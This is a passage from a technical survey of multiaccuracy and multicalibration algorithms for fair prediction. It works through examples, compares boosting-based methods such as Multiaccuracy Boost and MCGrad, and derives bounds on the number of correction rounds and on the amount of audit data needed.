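The theoretical analysis uses a much smaller step, η = α/4, which is 0.005 here, so each round raises the odds by only about half a percent. To pass the audit, the score on G has to reach 0.4, so the odds must grow by a factor of 2.67. Since ln(2.67)/0.005 is about 196.2, this takes 197 rounds.

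The small step guards against overshooting. If the tolerance is 0.004 and η = 1, the first correction takes the score to 0.405 and the next takes it to 0.649, almost 5 points too high. The violation of 0.0049 still exceeds the tolerance, so the auditor returns +1 and the loop moves the score back to 0.405, then keeps alternating between the two values forever.

An auditor that returns the average residual, rather than −1 or +1, avoids this because its corrections shrink as the error shrinks. But the violations it measures are also smaller, so it needs a tighter tolerance to fail the predictor.

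| Value of h on G | η | α | Corrections | Final score on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.405 |
| −1 or +1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 197 | 0.401 |
| −1 or +1 | 1 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.649 |
| −1 or +1 | 1 | 0.004 | never stops | alternates between 0.405 and 0.649 |
| Average residual | 1 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.516 |

At a tolerance of 0.02, the corrected predictor passes the audit, but its classifications are unchanged. A score of 0.405 still rounds down to negative, so the predictor still misclassifies the 60 percent of G who are positive. Only the runs that end above 0.5 change the classification, and they reduce the error rate on G from 60 to 40 percent. A user who cares about decisions rather than scores has to choose a tolerance tight enough to move the scores above 0.5.

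Large steps seem to work in practice. In their test on income data, Kim and colleagues used η = 1, and the loop stopped after 50 rounds.

### What the loop shares with gradient boosting

Gradient boosting is a standard way to build an accurate model from many small decision trees. It starts from a constant prediction, fits a tree to the current errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and repeats. When the model predicts log-odds and the loss is cross-entropy, the slope of the loss for each case is the residual f(x) − y(x). Each step therefore trains a tree on the residuals and uses it to shift the log-odds. Multiaccuracy Boost performs the same calculation in step 5 if its auditor is a regression tree.

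Ordinary boosting learns everything from its training data, so it benefits from a large data set and an expressive collection of trees. Multiaccuracy Boost instead starts from f₀, which already contains most of the knowledge, and has only a small audit set for improving it. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the auditor to simple functions to limit overfitting.

The other important difference is when training stops. Developers usually stop gradient boosting after a preset number of trees, or when the loss on held-out cases stops falling. Neither rule measures how large a violation remains. Multiaccuracy Boost stops only when the auditor finds no violation above α, so stopping certifies that the final predictor has passed an audit. Kim and colleagues point out that standard boosting gives no such certificate in general.

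This advantage comes from the measurement rather than from a better correction. If gradient boosting ran until no tree could reduce the training loss further, the training residuals would be uncorrelated with every tree in the class it searches, which is multiaccuracy on the training data. A developer could also stop an ordinary boosting run early and audit the result.

The loop also provides no certificate if it ends before the predictor passes the audit. Pfisterer gives a default limit of five rounds, and a run that reaches this limit with the violation still above α has improved the predictor without passing the audit. Stopping there can still be reasonable. Ye and Li find that further rounds can reduce the remaining bias but make the predictions less accurate, and they recommend early stopping to control this trade-off.

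### Letting the auditor see the current score

Multiaccuracy Boost separates scores below 0.5 from those above it but makes no finer distinction. Suppose half of a group scores 0.15 and 35 percent of that half are positive, while the other half scores 0.45 and 25 percent are positive. Both scores are below 0.5, so the biases of −0.2 and +0.2 cancel. An auditor given only group membership would miss these errors, even though the predictor ranks the two halves in the wrong order. An auditor that also receives the score can find such errors, and the loop can then be used to target multicalibration.

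The simplest way to supply the score is to divide the predictions into more than two score ranges, or buckets, and audit each one separately. In the package that Pfisterer documents, two buckets with a multiplicative update give Multiaccuracy Boost, and ten buckets with an additive update give the original multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

An additive update subtracts η·h(x) from the score itself. If the auditor returns the average residual of −0.4 on G, one additive update with η = 1 raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6, whereas the multiplicative update needed six rounds to reach 0.516. But if the auditor returns −1, the additive update gives 1.2, which is not a valid score, so the algorithm must clip it to 1.

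Either the original or the current score can define the buckets. Multicalibration concerns the final scores people receive, so the current score is the natural choice. Ye and Li use it by default in their general version of the algorithm, with the original score as an option. Pfisterer's package keeps the original buckets unless the user sets it to recompute them each round.

Buckets also have drawbacks. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes two existing algorithms that allow only a fixed list of score values. One version of MCBoost checks every combination of group and score value and, where the error is largest, replaces the score with the true average. LSBoost fits a small model to all the cases at each score value, rounds the results to the nearest allowed values, and repeats. With ten evenly spaced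 values, rounding can shift a score by up to 5 percentage points. With a hundred, the shift is small, but there are far fewer cases at each value from which to estimate an error.

### One run of boosting instead of a loop

Jin and colleagues remove both the buckets and the outer loop. They run ordinary gradient boosting once, on top of the original predictor, with trees that split on whether the original score is at least some value v and whether the person belongs to a particular group. Each tree adds a separate correction for each of the four combinations, and the sum of many trees can correct every group differently at every score. The boosting software chooses the values of v, so nobody has to round the scores.

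One run may not be enough, because the trees split on the score before correction, while multicalibration is a condition on the corrected score. Suppose everyone starts with a score of 0.5 and there are two overlapping groups, A and B. A quarter of people belong to neither group, a quarter only to A, a quarter only to B, and a quarter to both. The trees can give A one correction and B another, but members of both groups just get the sum of the two corrections.

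| Membership | True rate | Score after one run | Score after a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Only A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Only B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Both groups | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

After one run, the average score in each group is right, but all the individual scores are off by 5 points. The new scores now separate the people in both groups from everyone else, which the old score of 0.5 did not. A second run that splits on the new scores can therefore correct all of them. (In their software, Jin and colleagues also let a tree ask about two groups, which would solve this example in one run. The same problem could still arise with a pattern that involves three groups.)

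Their guarantee depends on a condition that they call loss saturation. If a second run would reduce the average squared error by at most ε_loss, and rounding the scores to a finite list in order to measure calibration adds ε_round, then

multicalibration error ≤ √(ε_loss + ε_round)

In the example, the second run reduces the squared error by 0.05² = 0.0025. The bound is therefore 0.05, exactly how far the scores were off.

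Jin and colleagues do not prove that saturation will occur, but they report that this condition held in all their tests on census tables, images and text. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) call the condition restrictive in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, but a user can at least check it by running the procedure again and measuring the improvement on held-out data. This check has much the same role as the stopping test in Multiaccuracy Boost.

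### Repeating the run with the new scores

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, restore the outer loop. They developed their algorithm at Meta, and it repeats a full run of gradient boosting as follows:

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation.
2. Train a set of boosted trees on the rest, with the previous round's score as an extra feature, and add their output to the log-odds of that score.
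3. Multiply the resulting log-odds by a constant, usually very close to 1, chosen to minimise the training loss.
4. Compute the loss on the validation data. If it has fallen, start another round with the new scores.
5. Once the loss stops falling, keep the number of rounds that worked best and train that many again on all the data.

The constant in step 3 saves time. Boosting software shrinks each tree's contribution by design, which leaves the final log-odds slightly too small. Trees represent a uniform rescaling poorly, so without the constant the next round could use many trees to correct the log-odds.

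MCGrad requires the user to name features, such as age and country, but not groups. Its trees split on those features, and any combination of splits that reduces the loss can define a group. Tax and colleagues argue that having to define groups such as "adults in the US" has kept companies from using multicalibration, partly because the right definitions change with laws and policies.

Giving the trees the previous score also creates a new way to overfit. A small sample of cases with very low scores may contain no positive labels by chance. A tree could isolate these cases and push their scores towards zero, even though some similar people will turn out to be positive. Requiring a minimum number of cases in each branch does not prevent this, so Tax and colleagues instead require a minimum for the sum of f(x)·(1 − f(x)) over the cases in a branch. A hundred cases with scores of 0.5 contribute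 25 to this sum, but a hundred with scores of 0.01 contribute only about 1, so a branch needs far more cases when their scores are extreme.

MCGrad stops when the validation loss stops falling, rather than when the largest violation is small enough. This protects accuracy, because the algorithm returns the original predictor if the first round raises the validation loss. But it does not certify that the largest violation is small, since a subgroup error can remain when the algorithm stops.

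There is still reason to expect the error to shrink. After each round, the residuals in the training data are nearly uncorrelated with every tree that splits on the previous score. Multicalibration requires the same for trees that split on the new score. If a round barely changes the scores, the two conditions are almost the same, so the size of the last change limits the remaining error. Tax and colleagues derived a limit of this kind but did not prove that the changes shrink to zero. Haimovich and colleagues later proved that they do, under conditions on the loss and the step size, if each boosting run comes close enough to the best possible fit. They could not simply reuse the theory of ordinary boosting, because one of MCGrad's features changes every round.

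### Subtracting the error once

The kernel method of Long and colleagues skips the repetition altogether. They compute the function with the largest violation once and subtract a multiple of it from every score:

corrected score = f(x) − λ·h(x), cut off at 0 and 1

They try values of λ between 0 and 1 on separate validation data and choose the one that changes the predictor least while bringing the violation of h down to α. If no value achieves this, they use the one that leaves the smallest violation.

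Long and colleagues choose λ using the function h that described the original predictor's errors. After the correction, a different function may have the largest violation, and only a second audit would find it. They acknowledge that one step is not generally enough for the flexible kernels they use in practice. In most of their experiments, though, when they measured the violation again on test data, it was below their limit of 0.01.

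They do state that one step removes the violation completely if the kernel is linear, meaning that h is a weighted sum of the features. Their derivation also requires the features to be uncorrelated and have the same scale. Suppose two uncorrelated features have squares that average 1 and 4. Removing the residual's correlation with the first takes λ = 1, and with the second λ = 1/4, so no single value removes both. Least-squares regression would find the right weight for each feature, but the kernel formula does not.

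The method has no multicalibration guarantee either. To improve calibration, Long and colleagues add a separate step that remaps the scores without changing their order.

### Letting people propose the groups

All of these methods leave the search to a learning algorithm. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, open it to anyone, following the example of software companies that pay people to find security flaws. A participant submits a group together with a model that does better on it. The model is required because a high error rate alone does not show that anyone could do better. For example, a face recognition system will make many mistakes on partly covered faces, and these may be unavoidable.

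The organiser checks each submission on held-out data by multiplying the group's share of the population by the reduction in its error rate. If someone submits G with a model that classifies everyone in G as positive, the error rate on G falls from 60 to 40 percent. The product is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is also the reduction in the overall error rate. If the product is large enough, the organiser accepts the submission, and the proposed model then classifies the group's members while the old model classifies everyone else.

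Repeating this produces a list of groups, each with its own model, and each person gets the model of the most recent group they belong to. Because groups can overlap, a new entry could undo an earlier improvement. A model that is better for people under thirty overall might do worse on those who are also in G. After each accepted submission, the algorithm checks whether an earlier version of the list did better on any of the earlier groups. If so, it adds a repair that sends members of that group back to the earlier version.

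Globus-Harris and colleagues tried this on census data, using decision trees trained separately on demographic groups. When the task was to predict employment, the repairs sent all young people back to the tree trained on young people. But for Black and Native American people, some repairs pointed to an earlier version of the whole list, which had been more accurate for them than the trees trained only on their own data.

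This method reduces the error rate, or another measure of loss, rather than the average residual. It also replaces the model for a group, whereas Multiaccuracy Boost only shifts the model's scores. Participants can propose groups and models as complicated as they like, because the organiser only has to test them, not search for them.

### Auditing during training

Kearns and colleagues make the auditor part of training by setting up a game between two players. The Learner chooses a classifier from a fixed class, and the Auditor chooses a subgroup on which that classifier violates the fairness requirement. The Learner's loss is the classification error plus a penalty for the violation, and the Auditor gains whatever the Learner loses. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice, and the Learner has the most accurate solution that meets the requirement.

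The paper gives two ways to reach the equilibrium. In one, the Learner responds to all the subgroups chosen so far, with random noise, and the Auditor responds with the worst subgroup for the Learner's current choice. This provably gets close to the equilibrium in a manageable number of steps, but each step takes a lot of computation. In the other, fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. The steps are simpler and faster, and the method converged rapidly in tests, but it is proven only to converge eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Both methods produce a probability distribution over classifiers, so the final system picks a classifier at random from that distribution for each decision.

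Only someone who can train the model can use this method. The Learner must also choose from a fixed class of classifiers, while Multiaccuracy Boost can add functions that the original model could not represent. Kim and colleagues argue that this is why their corrections improve accuracy while the constraints in the game reduce it. But some of the accuracy is lost because of the goal itself. Kearns and colleagues want equal false positive rates or equal rates of positive classifications across groups, and accurate scores can violate both.

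## How many rounds the loop needs

If the step size is too large, the loop may never stop. In the worked example, a step of η = 1 and a tolerance of 0.004 made the scores of group G alternate between 0.405 and 0.649 forever. Kim and colleagues prove that a small enough step prevents this, and they bound the number of rounds. Their proof assumes that the loop has enough labelled cases to measure every average to within a small error.

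### Every correction lowers the loss

The proof tracks the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the population. With natural logarithms, the loss of one case is

−log f(x) if the label is 1, and −log(1 − f(x)) if the label is 0

A positive case that scores 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that scores 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. No score exceeds 1, so the loss is never negative. If every correction lowers the average loss by at least a fixed amount, the number of corrections is therefore limited.

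To find that amount, write q for the odds f/(1 − f). In terms of the odds, the loss is log(1 + q) − y·log q. A correction multiplies q by exp(−ηh), so the loss falls by

log(1 + q) − log(1 + q·exp(−ηh)) − η·h·y

Two standard inequalities turn this into something simpler. For z between −1 and 1, exp(z) is at most 1 + z + z², and log(1 + u) is never more than u. Applying the first with z = −ηh and then the second, and using q/(1 + q) = f, gives

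fall in loss for x ≥ η·h(x)·(f(x) − y(x)) − η²·h(x)²

The first term is η times the product that the auditor averages to get the violation. The second term allows for overshooting. Since h(x)² is at most 1, averaging over the population gives

fall in average loss ≥ η · violation − η²

The remaining step deals with measurement error. Kim and colleagues assume that each measured violation is within α/4 of the true one, and the loop makes a correction only if the measured violation is at least 3α/4. A predictor that passes therefore has a true violation of at most α, and one that fails has a true violation of at least α/2. Each correction then lowers the average loss by at least

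η(α/2 − η)

This is largest at η = α/4, where it equals α²/16. The loss starts at some value and cannot fall below zero, so

number of rounds ≤ 16 × (starting loss) / α²

This bound does not depend on the number of features or the size of the audit class. The proof also does not require a good auditor, because any function with a large enough violation lowers the loss. A poor auditor makes the loop stop sooner and leaves more bias in the classifier.

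The bound on the number of rounds depends on the starting predictor only through its loss. A predictor that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the loop needs at most about 11/α² rounds even without a trained model to start from. But if any positive case has a score of exactly 0, the loss is infinite and there is no bound. This fits how the algorithm works, since it can never change such a score.

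### Why the example took far fewer rounds

If the predictor in the worked example has a starting loss of 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.02, the bound is 16 × 0.5/0.0004 = 20,000 rounds. The loop actually needed 197 rounds with the theoretical step of 0.005, and one round with a step of 1.

Most of the hundredfold gap between 20,000 and 197 arises because the bound allows for the loss falling to zero. The 197 corrections lowered the loss only from 0.50 to 0.47, about a seventeenth of the drop that the bound allows for. Even a perfect correction of G would leave a loss of 0.46, because nobody can predict which members of G will turn out to be positive.

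The other factor, about six, comes from the size of each fall. The falls averaged 0.00015, while the guaranteed minimum is α²/16 = 0.000025. The allowance for measurement error accounts for a factor of three, because with exact averages a failing predictor would have a violation of at least α rather than α/2, which would triple the guaranteed fall. The remaining factor of about two is mostly because the violation on G started at 0.04, twice the tolerance.

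The proof guarantees nothing for η = 1, because η(α/2 − η) is then negative. The single large correction still lowered the average loss by 0.03, about 1,200 times the minimum guaranteed for a small step. It worked because the bias on G happened to be large. In the run that never stopped, the move from 0.649 back to 0.405 raised the loss on G from 0.68 to 0.75, which cannot happen with a small step.

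A user who knows roughly how large the bias is can take much larger steps without losing the guarantee. The function h that equals −1 on G is zero for 90 percent of people, so the average of h² is 0.1 rather than 1. With exact averages, a correction then lowers the loss by at least 0.1 × η × (|b| − η), where b is the current bias on G. A step of η = 0.2 is therefore safe as long as the bias exceeds 0.2, which it does whenever G fails the audit. With this step size, the loop finishes in five rounds.

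Halving the tolerance α quadruples the bound on the number of rounds. Limiting the bias to 5 percentage points in every group that makes up a tenth of the population requires α = 0.005, which gives a bound of 320,000 rounds. The same limit for every group that makes up a hundredth requires α = 0.0005 and up to 32 million rounds. Each round adds a stored function to the corrected predictor, so the bound limits the predictor's size as well as the running time.

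### An auditor that learns the slope of the loss

Kim and colleagues prove a much smaller bound on the number of rounds when the auditor predicts the slope of the cross-entropy loss instead of the residual. Large errors then produce large corrections, and each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining loss.

The fraction depends on a smoothing parameter L, which limits the auditor's output: the average of h² may be at most L times the current loss. With a step of 1/(8L), each round multiplies the loss by at most exp(−1/(64L)). Bringing the loss down to α therefore takes at most

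64 · L · log(starting loss / α) rounds

With L = 10, a starting loss of 0.5 and α = 0.02, this bound is about 2,060 rounds. Halving α adds only about 440 rounds, whereas the earlier bound rises from 20,000 to 80,000.

However, this counts the rounds until the loss falls to α, which is much harder to achieve than getting the largest violation down to α. A residual is never larger in size than the loss on the same case. If the average loss is 0.02, the residuals average at most 0.02 in size, so no function with values between −1 and 1 can have a violation above 0.02. But a predictor with a loss that low is almost perfect. In the worked example the loss cannot go below 0.46, so the loop can never end by bringing the loss down to α.

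The loop instead ends because the auditor also returns zero when it cannot fit the slopes closely enough. At least half of their mean square has to be predictable from the features, and often more. In G, where everyone scores 0.2, the slope is −1/0.2 = −5 for the 60 percent who are positive and 1/0.8 = +1.25 for the other 40 percent. The best prediction for people with identical features is the average, −2.5, which leaves 60 percent of the mean square unexplained. The auditor therefore returns zero in the first round, and the loop stops without correcting the bias of −0.4. Including people outside G only makes the fit worse, because their slopes are entirely unpredictable.

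The fast bound is therefore meant for labels that the features almost determine, such as whether a clear photograph shows a man or a woman. It is of little use to a lender, because borrowers' outcomes depend heavily on luck. A user can still train the auditor on slopes but use the ordinary violation to decide when to stop. Stopping then means what it usually does, and the bound of 16 × (starting loss)/α² still applies if the user scales h to lie between −1 and 1 and keeps the step small.

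### What calibration within groups costs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same kind of argument, but they track the squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities, averaged over the population. This average starts at 1 or less. Their α is the largest bias allowed within a group, not an average over everyone, and γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

Their simpler algorithm only removes the average bias of each group. It shifts a whole group's scores by the measured bias, which lowers the squared distance by at least 3α²γ/16, so it stops after at most

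16 / (3α²γ) corrections

For a group G that makes up a tenth of the population and a permitted bias of 0.2, this is 1,333 corrections instead of 20,000. Multiaccuracy Boost gives G the same protection with a tolerance of 0.02. Fewer corrections are needed because an algorithm that shifts scores by the bias it has just measured takes large steps when the bias is large, while a fixed step of α/4 has to be small enough for the worst case.

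Multicalibration requires many more. The algorithm now divides the scores into ranges of width λ and corrects one range within one group at a time. It ignores any range that contains less than a fraction αλ of its group, so the smallest set it ever corrects is a share αλγ of the population. Each correction lowers the squared distance by at least α²/16 times that share, which gives at most

16 / (α³λγ) corrections

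The 2017 paper states this bound as O(1/(α³λγ)), or O(1/(α⁴γ)) when λ is about the same size as α. With α = λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the bound comes to 25.6 million corrections, compared with about 21,000 for removing average bias alone. At these values, the smallest set the algorithm may correct is one person in 4,000, and correcting predictions for so few people barely changes the average over everyone.

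These figures count corrections, not computing time. If the algorithm checks every group and score range, one pass over the 3.7 million combinations of four features, with twenty score ranges each, means computing 74 million averages. If a weak agnostic learner exists for the class, it can replace this search.

The number of corrections also limits how complicated the final predictor can be. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if a circuit of s elementary logical operations can decide membership in each group, then a multicalibrated predictor exists with a circuit of size O(s/(α⁴γ)), regardless of the number of groups. A predictor can therefore be calibrated on very many groups and still be fairly compact, provided that each group is simple to describe and not too small.

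Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, look for something between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration. They multiply the residual by a weight function w of the score as well as by a function c from the audit class, and require

−α ≤ E[ c(x) · w(f(x)) · (f(x) − y(x)) ] ≤ α

for every c and every w. If w is always 1, this is multiaccuracy. Degree-2 multicalibration also allows w(f) = f, degree 3 adds w(f) = f², and so on.

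Adding the single weight w(f) = f catches errors that multiaccuracy misses. In the earlier example, every member of the group has an even chance of the positive label but scores either 1 or 0. Weighting by the score leaves only the half who scored 1, whose average residual is +0.5. If the group is a tenth of the population, the weighted violation is 0.025, which fails the test at α = 0.02.

The proof again uses the squared distance to the true probabilities. For a problem with l possible labels, so that l = 2 for yes-or-no outcomes, this distance is at most 2 and each correction lowers it by at least α²/(4l). The algorithm therefore stops after at most

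8l / α² rounds

For two labels and α = 0.02, the bound is 40,000 rounds, whatever the degree. A higher degree makes each round take more computation, since the algorithm may have to run the weak learner once for every weight function.

The bound even covers weight functions that equal 1 in a narrow range of scores and 0 elsewhere, which gives full multicalibration, but limiting the bias within each range requires a smaller tolerance α. A tolerance of 0.02 limits the average bias to 0.2 in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. To get the same limit in each of ten score ranges of equal population within that group, α has to be 0.002, which raises the bound to 4 million rounds. Gopalan and colleagues therefore argue that the lower degrees are preferable when data and computing time are limited.

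### Feeding the score back into the trees

Meta's MCGrad algorithm does a full run of gradient boosting in each round and gives the trees the previous round's score as an extra feature. A single round can contain a hundred trees or more. Haimovich and colleagues prove how quickly the changes between rounds shrink.

Proofs about ordinary gradient boosting do not apply from one round to the next here, because they assume a fixed set of features. With fixed features, the trees can make the same corrections in every round, and boosting is descent on a fixed convex function. When the score is a feature, the possible corrections change after every round. For example, a tree that splits at a score of 0.3 selects different people once the scores have changed. The older theory still describes what happens within a single round, because the score feature stays the same during that round.

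Haimovich and colleagues get around this by using only what happens to the loss in each round. The argument is easiest to follow with squared error, full-sized steps and a boosting run that finds the best possible fit. The mean squared error on the training data then falls in each round by exactly the mean squared change in the scores. It cannot fall below zero, so the squared changes over all rounds add up to no more than the starting error. If that is 0.16, then among the first T rounds there must be one whose mean squared change is at most 0.16/T. Taking the square root gives

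smallest root-mean-square change in T rounds ≤ 0.4 / √T

This is 0.04 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 400. The general theorem has the same 1/√T rate for cross-entropy and other smooth losses, with different constants.

Tax and colleagues had already shown that a small change in the scores implies a small multicalibration error. In the squared-error example, a function with values between −1 and 1 has a violation no larger than the root-mean-square change in the scores. Reducing the violation to α therefore takes on the order of 1/α² rounds, and the bound for Multiaccuracy Boost grows at the same rate.

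The result applies only to the round with the smallest change, which need not be the last. If each boosting run falls short of the best fit by a constant amount, some error remains however many rounds follow. For cross-entropy, the proof also requires the log-odds to stay bounded, which can fail if the trees perfectly separate the positive and negative training cases. The main theorem also omits MCGrad's step of multiplying the log-odds by a constant after each run. Haimovich and colleagues prove that a similar rescaling preserves the 1/√T rate for squared error, but not for cross-entropy. These results only describe training error, and error on new people can start to rise while training error is still falling.

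Under stronger conditions, the changes shrink geometrically. For squared error and a perfect fit in each round, every change is at most ρ times the one before, where

ρ = 1 − η + η · K · D

Here D is the overall size of the starting residuals, and K measures how fast the set of available corrections changes with the scores. If K·D is below 1, so is ρ. For example, with η = 0.5 and K·D = 0.8, ρ is 0.9, and 22 rounds cut the change to a tenth. At a rate of 1/√T, the same reduction requires multiplying the number of rounds by a hundred.

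Ordinary decision trees do not meet this condition. If a tree splits at a score of 0.3, changing someone's score from 0.299 to 0.301 puts them in a different branch, so the available corrections can change abruptly after a tiny change in the scores. Linear models and trees with gradual splits can meet the condition. Haimovich and colleagues still saw roughly geometric decay with ordinary trees, and suggest that a large sum of trees behaves almost smoothly.

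### Where the scores end up

Ye and Li describe the final scores, which a bound on the number of rounds does not, for a general version of the loop that adds a multiple of the auditor's function to the predictor in each round. If the corrections settle down, the scores converge to the predictor with the lowest expected loss among all those the loop could reach. This set contains the starting predictor plus any sum of multiples of functions in the audit class, along with the limits of such sums.

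Ye and Li describe the limit as a projection. With squared error, it is the reachable predictor closest to the true probabilities. For other losses, the Bregman divergence replaces squared distance as the measure of closeness. Here, that divergence is the extra loss compared with the best possible predictor.

A projection can leave errors uncorrected, as the earlier example with two overlapping groups, A and B, shows. Suppose the auditor can add a constant, a correction for A and a correction for B, but none for their combination. With squared error, the scores converge to those that a single run of boosting produced in that example, each 5 points from the true rate. More rounds cannot help, because no sum of those corrections has a lower squared error.

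In the limit, the residual is uncorrelated with every function in the reachable set, including those outside the audit class, so the reachable set determines what the loop can eventually correct. When the audit class is a fixed list of group indicators, the reachable set adds only weighted sums of those indicators. The difference is large for small decision trees, because adding many of them can produce patterns that no single tree contains.

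Ye and Li assume that the corrections converge but do not prove it, so their theorem identifies the limit without guaranteeing that one exists. If the scores are clipped to stay between 0 and 1, the residual is still uncorrelated with the reachable functions provided that clipping becomes unnecessary after some round and the final scores stay away from 0 and 1. Even then, the limit may not be the projection.

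Their convergence rate depends on the quality of the auditor, which they measure with a number κ between 0 and 1. In each round, the auditor has to find a function whose normalised violation is at least κ times the largest one in the reachable set. The excess loss after B rounds, compared with the limit, is then at most

4 · c · R² / (κ² · B)

where R is the greatest distance between the scores and their limit along the way, and c describes how sharply the loss curves (½ for squared error). With squared error, R = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, the bound is 0.32/B, or 0.0032 after 100 rounds. An auditor half as good would need four times as many rounds.

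The 1/B rate bounds the excess loss, while the 1/√T rate of Haimovich and colleagues bounds the violation, so the two can't be compared directly. With squared error, a normalised violation of v means that one more correction could lower the loss by at least v²/2. An excess loss of 0.0032 therefore still allows a violation as high as 0.08, and the bound on the violation shrinks as 1/√B.

Ye and Li also prove a geometric rate under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the loss to be steep wherever it is far above its minimum. Squared error satisfies this condition. In that case, an auditor with κ = 0.5 removes at least a quarter of the remaining excess loss in each round, so 17 rounds remove at least 99 percent of the initial excess.

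The assumption about κ is demanding because, in every round, one small tree has to capture a fixed share of an error that only a sum of many trees might describe fully. The usual tree-growing algorithm can fail completely, as in the population split by race and gender, where no first question improves the prediction. Its κ is then zero, and Ye and Li's rates do not apply. Kim and colleagues' bound still holds, but only because it counts rounds until the auditor finds nothing, which here happens immediately.

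### The bounds side by side

The tolerance α means different things in these results. Kim and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues average over the whole population, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average within each group, and Ye and Li divide the violation by the size of h.

| Result | Bound | Main assumptions | What holds at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, residual auditor | 16 × (starting loss)/α² rounds | Step of α/4; averages accurate to α/4 | The auditor's function has a violation of at most α; multiaccuracy if the auditor reliably finds violations in the class |
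| Kim and colleagues, slope auditor | 64·L·log(starting loss/α) rounds | Auditor predicts at least half of the mean square of the slopes | Either the loss is at most α, or the fit was too poor and bias may remain |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, average bias | 16/(3α²γ) corrections | Every group has a share of at least γ | Bias of at most α in every group |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, multicalibration | 16/(α³λγ) corrections | As above, with score ranges of width λ | Calibration error of at most α + λ in every group, except for a fraction α of its members |
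| Gopalan and colleagues | 8l/α² rounds | Weak agnostic learner for the class; l labels | Weighted violation of at most α for every function and weight |
| Haimovich and colleagues, general | Smallest change shrinks as 1/√T | Near-perfect fit in each round; bounded log-odds for cross-entropy | No stopping test; a small change implies a small error on the training data |
| Haimovich and colleagues, geometric | Change shrinks by a factor ρ per round | Squared error; perfect fit; available corrections move slowly | As above |
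| Ye and Li, general | Excess loss of at most 4cR²/(κ²B) | Corrections settle down; auditor finds a share κ of the largest violation | Normalised violation of at most α/κ for every reachable function |
| Ye and Li, geometric | Excess loss shrinks by a fixed fraction per round | As above, plus the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition | As above |

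## How much data an audit needs

The bounds on the number of rounds assume that the loop can measure every average accurately, which requires labelled cases. The number of cases needed depends mainly on how many groups the auditor searches, because a wide search always finds some groups that look biased by chance.

### Chance patterns in a wide search

In the worked example, 1,000 audit cases include about 100 members of G. Their residuals have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.05. The true bias is −0.4, and the auditor would usually measure it as between −0.5 and −0.3. With only 100 audit cases, about 10 are members of G, the standard error is 0.15, and the measured bias could easily be anywhere from −0.7 to −0.1.

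That may be enough to judge one group that somebody named in advance. But suppose the auditor checks 1,000 groups, none of them biased. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 will look biased anyway, and an auditor that returns the worst group it finds will return one of those. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5 percent by the number of groups searched. The table shows how large a measured bias must then be to count as significant, if residuals vary as much as they do in G. (The last column is only a rough guide, because averages of ten cases do not follow a normal curve closely.)

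| Groups searched | Standard errors required | Bias required, 100 people in the group | Bias required, 10 people in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 3.7 million | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Searching all 3.7 million combinations of four features, instead of testing a single group, less than triples how large a bias must be for the audit to detect it. The number of group members in the audit set matters more. With 100 members of G, the audit can detect G's bias of 0.4 in a search of millions of groups, but with 10 it can't do so even in a search of 1,000.

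### The sample bound

Kim and colleagues describe the richness of an audit class by a single number, its dimension d(C). Up to a constant factor,

m = ( d(C) + log(1/δ) ) / α²

random cases are enough to measure the violation of every function in the class to within α, with a probability of at most δ that any of the measurements is further off. For a finite class, the dimension is at most the logarithm of the number of functions. For functions that only answer yes or no, it is at most the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can divide up in every possible way. The class of groups "everyone older than a" has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can include the younger of two people and leave out the older. For other functions, the metric entropy plays the same role. It measures how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class.

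For a finite class of |C| functions, Hoeffding's inequality gives the constant, so 2·ln(2|C|/δ)/α² cases are enough. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, that is about 18,000 cases for one function and 94,000 for the 3.7 million combinations. The class of depth-five decision trees over the same 50 features has a dimension of about 143 instead of 15 and requires about 740,000 cases.

These figures are for one audit. After a correction, the predictor depends on the audit set, so Kim and colleagues assume a fresh audit set in every round. The total over T rounds is then, up to logarithmic factors,

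T · ( d(C) + log(1/δ) ) / α²

Since the bound on T grows as 1/α², the total grows as 1/α⁴, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16. The convergence proof also requires averages accurate to α/4, which raises the number of cases per round from 94,000 to 1.5 million. Over the 20,000 rounds that the theory allows at this tolerance, the total is 30 billion labelled cases, more than three times the world's population.

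No one audits with that much data. Kim and colleagues used 3,017 people in their income test and 855 photographs in the smaller of their two face tests. They describe their bound as generic and did not try to optimise it. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, but the violation on G is zero for nine people in ten, so it varies much less. With a thousand cases, its estimated average is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.006. Most of the data requirement comes from the factor T, though, so later work has concentrated on reusing the data.

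### Using the same data in every round

The usual sampling guarantee covers questions fixed before anyone sees the data. But in the loop, each correction depends on what the auditor found in the sample, and the next question is about the corrected predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable in multicalibration, because the current scores define the sets to check. A correction that changes the scores also changes which people the next check covers.

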